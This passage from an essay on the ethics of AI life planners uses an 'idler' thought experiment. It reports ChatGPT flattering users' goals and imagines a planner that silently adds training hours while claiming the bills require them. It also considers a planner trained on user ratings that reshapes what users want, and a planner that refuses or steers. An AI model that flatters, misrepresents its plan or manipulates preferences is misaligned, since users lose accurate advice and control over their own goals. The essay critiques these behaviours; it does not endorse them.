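Schimpf and colleagues suggest that losing some commitment could protect people, if spelling out a goal shows them that it doesn't suit them. Someone who gives up on a marathon after seeing the training schedule may have made a good decision.

Software that encourages every goal would make people less likely to discover that a goal is wrong. For *Your plan may succeed, but what about failure?*, Wang and Liu (2025) interviewed 14 people, aged from 20 to over 80, who had used ChatGPT to plan things such as losing weight, a trip to Japan and learning more about the world in old age. ChatGPT helped them divide large tasks into steps, which one participant said gave them "a sense of control". But the plans were often generic and too optimistic, with little about what might go wrong. Another participant said, "If it didn't compliment people so much, it would be more believable."

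If ChatGPT praises whatever goal a person brings, its praise isn't evidence that the goal is good. Wang and Liu didn't follow up to see whether participants carried out their plans. Their sessions also began with a topic the participant and researcher had agreed on, so we can learn little from them about how often people ask a chatbot what they should want.

To find out whether people write better goals for themselves than software does, researchers would have to follow people with each kind of goal for years and compare how their lives went. They would also need a standard of well-being, and which one they chose could change the result. A hedonist might prefer the goals that led to the most pleasant years, while a perfectionist in Hurka's style might prefer those that led to the greatest achievements. Ownership of a goal can't replace such a standard, because the unwell idler might write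 "be idle" herself, feel certain that the goal is hers and act on it every day, and still be better off with treatment and a different goal.

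## What a planner may do with a goal it could question

The planner in the 112-hour example accepted "be idle" because it could only compare plans with a goal it already had. A planner built on a language model can also discuss the goal. Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues write in *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) that people may turn to such software "when making long-term plans or choosing life goals". The planner's makers therefore have to decide what it should do when someone asks for an idle life.

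### From carrying out the plan to refusing it

The planner intrudes least by returning the plan for 15 hours of work and 87 free hours. The user's authority over her goals justifies this, and the contented idler needs nothing more.

Asking what she means intrudes only slightly, and sometimes the planner can't avoid it, because "Be idle" fits both a lifelong 15-hour week and fifteen years of full-time work followed by none. Asking may also help the unwell idler, because if she can't name anything she would like to do with a free day, the planner has some reason to ask how she has been feeling. But Lyngs, Binns and colleagues (2018) note in *So, Tell Me What Users Want, What They Really, Really Want!* that people may choose differently depending on when someone asks and on whether the options sound like gains or losses. "How much free time would you like?" and "How much income would you give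 up?" could produce different plans for the same woman.

The planner could also point out the consequences of a goal. Fifteen hours at 20 an hour covers her costs exactly, so a 2 per cent rise in prices would leave her 6 short every week. Telling her this helps her pursue her own goal and needs little justification. The supported idler should learn how much of his sister's free time his plan uses up. The discouraged idler already knows his odds of finding work, though, and a planner that repeats them may only reinforce his decision to give up.

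Suggesting alternatives goes further, because it shows the user goals she didn't enter. The discouraged idler has the most to gain, since he may have stopped looking before anyone offered him something suitable. The contented idler can easily ignore one suggestion, but repeated suggestions become nagging.

A planner that adds safeguards without being asked changes the plan. Most people would welcome a safeguard that protects their goal, such as a small emergency fund for someone who wants to live idly, as long as they know about it. It is harder to justify a safeguard that protects them from their goal in case they later want something else.

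Steering means arranging reminders, wording and the order of options so that the user drifts towards a different life. It raises the same problems as nudging. Reminders to see a doctor are defensible for the unwell idler because treatment may help her choose without committing her to any goal, whereas reminders about careers would commit her to someone else's goal.

Finally, the planner can refuse to help. The case for refusing is strongest with the supported idler, if his plan relies on work his sister hasn't agreed to do. Gabriel and colleagues point out that an assistant can help its user at someone else's expense, and that people's rights may matter more in such cases than the balance of benefit and harm. On that view, the planner shouldn't treat the sister's 25 hours as available until she agrees, however much her brother would enjoy them. The planner would not have this reason to refuse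 the contented idler.

Refusing is at least open, though it looks like the most intrusive response. The contented idler can do the subtraction herself or use another planner, whereas someone a planner steers may never realise there is anything to object to. Refusal does more harm when the user has no alternative. London and Heidari (2023) observe in *Beneficent Intelligence* that people who depend on a system for something important become especially vulnerable to its faults. Many of the people Dougherty designed his planner for would be in that position.

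### Three hours of training

Suppose the planner adds three hours of training a week to keep the contented idler's options open, and lists it as though paying the bills required it. It returns

112 − 10 − 15 − 3 = 84

free hours instead of 87, which costs her 156 hours a year.

London and Heidari give four conditions for interfering with a competent adult's choice for that person's own good. In their example, two friends are talking on a subway platform. One wants to go uptown but is so absorbed in the conversation that he boards a downtown train, and the other pulls him off. This meets all four conditions because the friend knows what the rider would choose if he were paying attention, the rider doesn't know a fact that would change his mind, there is no time to tell him, and pulling him off the train does him less harm than leaving him on it.

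The silent training fails the third condition because the planner is already giving her a written plan and could add a sentence to it. It probably also fails the first, since nobody has asked whether she wants a way back into full-time work.

London and Heidari also offer a model that helps explain what the planner takes from her. They represent how well a life goes by her own values with a separate score for each thing she cares about, and they don't add the scores. One life is better than another if it scores at least as high on everything and higher on something. Her best lives are the available ones that no other available life is better than. For each of these best lives, someone who interacts with her must leave her able to have a life that scores at least as high on everything.

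If she cares only about free time, the 87-hour week is better than the 84-hour week, and the planner has recommended a worse life than she could have had. If she also cares about security, and the training improves it, neither week is better by her values alone, so a planner that returns only the 84-hour week has made the choice for her. In both cases, the planner should have shown her the 87-hour week.

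The training would be easier to defend if it gave her more free time. Suppose a year of it raises her wage from 20 to 25 an hour. She then needs to work only 12 hours a week to earn 300, which leaves her 90 free hours. She loses 156 free hours in the first year and gains 156 in each later year, so she breaks even over two years and is 1,248 hours ahead over ten. A planner that maximises free time will therefore reject the training if it plans for one year and include it if it plans for ten, but she never entered a number of years.

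### Whether a planner can be neutral

Someone has to set the time horizon and decide how burdensome each activity is, and the planner will recommend different lives depending on those choices. If the idler enjoys cooking, a planner that counts it as a chore understates her free time. It may also overstate the burden of an hour of work if she likes her colleagues.

In the 1960s, Warren Teitelman argued that computers should do what users mean, even when they type something else. Lyngs and colleagues recall the complaint that his error-correcting systems did what Teitelman meant rather than what users meant. The contented idler could similarly complain that the three hours of training reflect the programmer's intentions rather than the idler's own.

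Most of Lyngs and colleagues' paper is a fictional conversation at a technology company whose product tells three billion people what to do next. The chief executive insists that the company is a "neutral platform" and asks for one measure of what users really want. Randy, an executive, proposes giving people more of whatever they keep doing and occasionally asking whether it is what they most want to be doing. Harald would have users look back over their activities and would try to minimise their regret. Nichola would learn from similar users with more life experience, or let people choose a philosopher or religion as their guide.

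The three proposals could give the contented idler different plans. Randy's system would ask her while she was idling, and if she said she was doing exactly what she wanted, it would let her continue. Harald's would help her start writing if she looked back on the year and wished she had written something. Nichola's would find few older users who stopped work at forty, so it would base its advice mainly on the lives of people who kept working. All three rely on what users do or say, but they aren't neutral, because someone first has to decide whose judgment counts and when.

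Inferring a goal from behaviour doesn't avoid this. Inverse reinforcement learning infers what someone is trying to achieve from what they do, often on the assumption that they choose well apart from random slips. Lyngs and colleagues note that a program using this method could infer that a smoker who keeps failing to quit wants to smoke. Avoiding that conclusion requires an assumption about which of his actions are mistakes.

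A defender of planners can reply that visible, adjustable defaults differ from hidden ones. The planner could show at the top of the page that it looks ten years ahead, counts cooking as a chore and has included three hours of training, and let the user change each of these. The programmer would still have chosen the starting plan, but the contented idler would delete the training in a few seconds and have her 87 hours back.

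This reply works for someone who knows what she wants, but many people never change a default, and the discouraged idler may take a suggested figure as expert advice. The planner also can't display every assumption, so someone has to choose which ones to show.

Designers could check whether a planner is biased towards work by giving it opposite goals, such as being idle and saving as much as possible. If the planner adds training to an idle week to keep the user's options open, it should for the same reason add some hours with friends to the saver's week, since friendships lapse as skills do. If it adjusts only the idler's week, its defaults favour work. The check can reveal a preference for work that the designers share and hadn't noticed, but it doesn't show which defaults are best.

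### What researchers and developers propose

Researchers usually call an AI system aligned if it behaves as people intend or want. Gabriel and colleagues think an assistant must answer to more than its user's wishes. They call an assistant aligned if it doesn't disproportionately favour itself, the user, the developer or society at the expense of one of the others. They would therefore want to know why the training is in the plan. The developer gains at the user's expense if it earns a commission on courses, and society does if a government supplied the planner and wants more tax revenue.

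If the training is there purely for her own good, they are more cautious. They say developers shouldn't go by preferences alone, because what a user prefers may not be good for her. They also say assistants shouldn't harm her well-being, but they take no position on whether assistants should try to raise everyone's well-being above some baseline. Developers who do try must be open about what they assume well-being is. This requirement would rule out the silent 84-hour plan but not one that explains the training.

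In *Positive Alignment*, Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026) argue that AI systems should actively support human flourishing as well as avoid harm, but in a way that is "user-authored". The group includes employees of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, writing in their own names. They distinguish guidance, where a user authorises a system to help her live up to her own higher aims, from imposition, where somebody else defines the aims or enforces them on her behalf. They accept that some people will want a system that simply follows instructions. In their view, a good adviser is like a doctor or lawyer whose client benefits from expert judgment and keeps the final choice.

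On this view, the contented idler can choose a planner that follows her instructions, while someone who knows she gives up too easily can choose one that argues with her. The unwell idler is a harder case, because her consent to guidance may be as doubtful as her goal.

Some of Laukkonen and colleagues' technical suggestions also suit idleness badly. They propose that a system's memory could rank long-term projects and considered values above impulsive requests, and that a growing sense of competence could be an early sign of flourishing. But an idler has deliberately given up projects, and lying on the grass doesn't make her more competent. They also want developers to train models on more examples of flourishing lives, which someone must select before any user has set any goals. They leave open when a system may resist a user's wishes for the sake of her long-term good, and who has the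 standing to define that good.

Even designers who want to improve people's characters have a reason to let them choose their own goals. In *Designing a Future Worth Wanting*, Gorichanaz (2022) recommends software that helps people cultivate virtues. He adopts seven practices for doing so from the philosopher Shannon Vallor, including choosing one's own goals and taking steps towards them.

London and Heidari start instead from people's freedom to form, pursue and revise a life plan. They hold that everyone is entitled to the basic capabilities this requires, and they use Nussbaum's list of them. Nobody may leave a person with no way to live that meets the minimum for every capability. But like Nussbaum, they let the person choose to live below a minimum, which protects an idler who lets her skills decline.

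The freedom to revise a plan doesn't necessarily support the training, because the minimum requires only that she keep at least one acceptable life, so she may give up many others. London and Heidari also consider the options a person has when she uses the system, but not how her choices change those options over a lifetime. Their model therefore can't determine how many options a woman of forty should preserve for herself at sixty.

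They would regard training she doesn't value as a weak benefit, like a speaker that lets someone play music without picking up a phone. A benefit is meaningful if it advances plans the person cares about or gives her more of the basic capabilities. By that standard, a planner could help the discouraged idler far more by finding him a real job than by planning an efficient way for him to give up.

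Developers also publish documents on how their models should behave. Laukkonen and colleagues say OpenAI's Model Spec sets out a hierarchy for resolving conflicts between instructions from the platform, from developers who build on its models, and from users. This hierarchy could matter to an idler whose employer supplies her planner and tells it to promote training. A December 2025 update to the Spec added instructions about character, such as to "be curious" and "be warm". The same researchers describe Anthropic's constitution for Claude, issued in January 2026, as about eighty pages long and based more on reasoning about ethics than on prohibitions. They think both documents already contain a good deal of positive alignment, but want future versions to specify which dimensions of well-being a model should support and how to balance conflicting ideas of the good life.

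Gabriel and colleagues expect the public to keep asking developers, "Who gave you the right to decide?" One answer is to consult the public. Laukkonen and colleagues report that OpenAI surveyed more than a thousand people worldwide and changed parts of its Model Spec where their views differed from its policies, though it rejected some proposals as too risky. Anthropic worked with the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, to have about a thousand people draft principles for training a model. Consultation may give a rule more legitimacy, but it offers limited protection to an unusual way of life, such as an idle one, because most of the people consulted may disapprove of it.

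### Scoring models on flourishing

*Measuring AI Alignment with Human Flourishing* (Hilliard, Jagadeesh and colleagues, 2025) presents the Flourishing AI Benchmark, which scores how well language models support human flourishing. It covers the six areas of VanderWeele's index and adds faith and spirituality. More than two thirds of its 1,229 questions have a correct answer. The rest ask for advice, for example on how to find a purpose in life. Other language models, instructed to act as experts in each area, grade the advice.

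The overall score is the geometric mean of the seven area scores, calculated by multiplying them together and taking the seventh root. A very low score in one area therefore lowers the overall score more than in an ordinary average.

Hilliard and colleagues tested 28 models released by mid-2025, so their results may not hold for current ones. OpenAI's o3 did best with 72 out of 100. None reached 90, the target they had set, which they admit is "somewhat arbitrary". Averaged across the models, the scores by area were:

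| Area | Average score |
|---|---|
| Finances | 81 |
| Health | 72 |
| Relationships | 67 |
| Happiness | 65 |
| Character | 58 |
| Meaning | 56 |
| Faith | 35 |

One objection is that the benchmark fixes the standard of a good life before anyone asks a question. VanderWeele regards a religious community as one route to flourishing rather than a component of it. Without the faith score, which was 43, o3's total would rise from 72 to 78 for the same answers.

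The grading rules also reward persuasion. Suppose one model gives the contented idler her 87-hour plan and explains the risks, while another urges her to volunteer, find a calling and join a congregation. The second reply would probably score higher. A reply can earn 12 points for reflecting the principles of an area, and another for strongly encouraging the user to act on them. It earns one point for acknowledging diverse values and circumstances, but none specifically for serving the user's stated goal.

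A benchmark needs some standard, and an advantage of this one is that anyone can read the weights and object to them. Hilliard and colleagues call it a starting point and acknowledge that it may favour Western ideas of well-being. They also note that finding out whether a model's advice helps people flourish would require following them over time. Their questions measure something more limited. For instance, a model earns credit under "meaning" for knowing what Kant thought morality requires, which is little evidence of whether it would help the unwell idler.

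The danger depends mainly on how developers use the score. If they use it as a check, they might find that a planner's financial advice never mentions health or friends. But if they trained a planner to maximise the score, it would default to the idea of a good life built into the benchmark, and its users probably wouldn't know that the benchmark exists.

### Advice that changes what people want

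Suppose the planner adds the training, praises the idler's progress and occasionally mentions how bored some people get when they stop working. A year later she enjoys the course, wants a job, and rates the plan 9 out of 10. Her rating is weak evidence that the planner was right, because the planner helped to produce it. If the planner had praised her notebooks on birds instead, she might have given the 87-hour plan a 9.

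A developer who trains a planner to earn high ratings will reward it for fitting plans to what users want, but also for changing what users want to fit its plans. The developer can't tell from the ratings alone which the planner has done.

Regret has the same weakness. In Lyngs and colleagues' dialogue, Nichola objects to Harald's use of regret as a measure because people who regret nothing may not appreciate what they could have had. But her own proposal to learn from older users has a problem too. Once those users have followed the planner's advice for decades, their preferences will partly reflect that advice, so the data will tend to confirm it.

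London and Heidari's model can't be used to detect the problem because it treats a person's values as fixed. The training was a loss of three free hours a week by the idler's original values, but the best thing in the plan by the values she has a year later. If we always used her earlier values, we would have to condemn good teachers, who also change what their students want, but always using her later ones would mean approving of any influence that left her satisfied.

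A better test is how the change came about. It matters whether she knew the planner was encouraging her to train, whether what it told her was accurate, and whether she could have stopped it. The remark about boredom could be true and still mislead her if the planner never mentioned the people who stopped work and were glad they did.

Researchers could measure the size of the effect by recruiting people who are undecided between two plans, assigning each person one at random, and asking a year later which plan is better. If each group prefers the plan it received, their approval is weak evidence that either plan is better.

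Laukkonen and colleagues want models to express uncertainty and point out trade-offs. They warn, "A system that always appears certain becomes an authority." This would help people who tend to defer, like the discouraged idler. But a planner that sounds modest can still influence its user through which trade-offs it mentions.

### The same advice for millions

A sister who tells the contented idler to keep up her French influences one life. Laukkonen and colleagues cite an estimate that more than a billion people use stand-alone AI systems each month. If a million people asked the same AI planner for an idle life and followed its plans, adding three hours of study a week to each plan would move three million hours a week from leisure to study.

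If that advice were mistaken, the mistake would also be harder to discover, because fewer people would have lived differently. Mill hoped people would learn from one another's ways of living, which they can do only if those ways differ.

Laukkonen and colleagues worry about a single "chokepoint" where a few developers embed their values in everyone's software. They cite research by Sorensen and colleagues in which standard alignment training made models' answers less varied and less like the spread of human opinion. That research covers only what models write, so it doesn't show that their users live more alike.

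A planner could also make lives more varied. If it showed a 15-hour week next to a 40-hour week, many users would see an option they had never considered.

Sorensen and colleagues distinguish three ways to make models more pluralistic. A model can present the whole range of defensible answers, let users choose a perspective, or give answers in the same proportions as people do. The first two would help an idler compare ways of life. The third would reproduce the variety of human opinion across a million users, but a particular woman would receive encouragement or a lecture by chance.

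Laukkonen and colleagues want communities to adapt models to their own standards, and propose a market in which people could buy a set of values separately from the underlying model. For example, a parent might get a set for homeschooling from an educational charity. The contented idler might find one that treats leisure as a serious aim. The discouraged idler would have more trouble, because he would need to know what he values before he could choose a set.

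Communities can also narrow people's choices. If the deferential wife's neighbours set the standard for her planner, it may recommend the life she already has. Laukkonen and colleagues want groups to be free to leave an arrangement and set up their own. She would need the same freedom within her group, and she could use it only if she knew that her planner had other settings.
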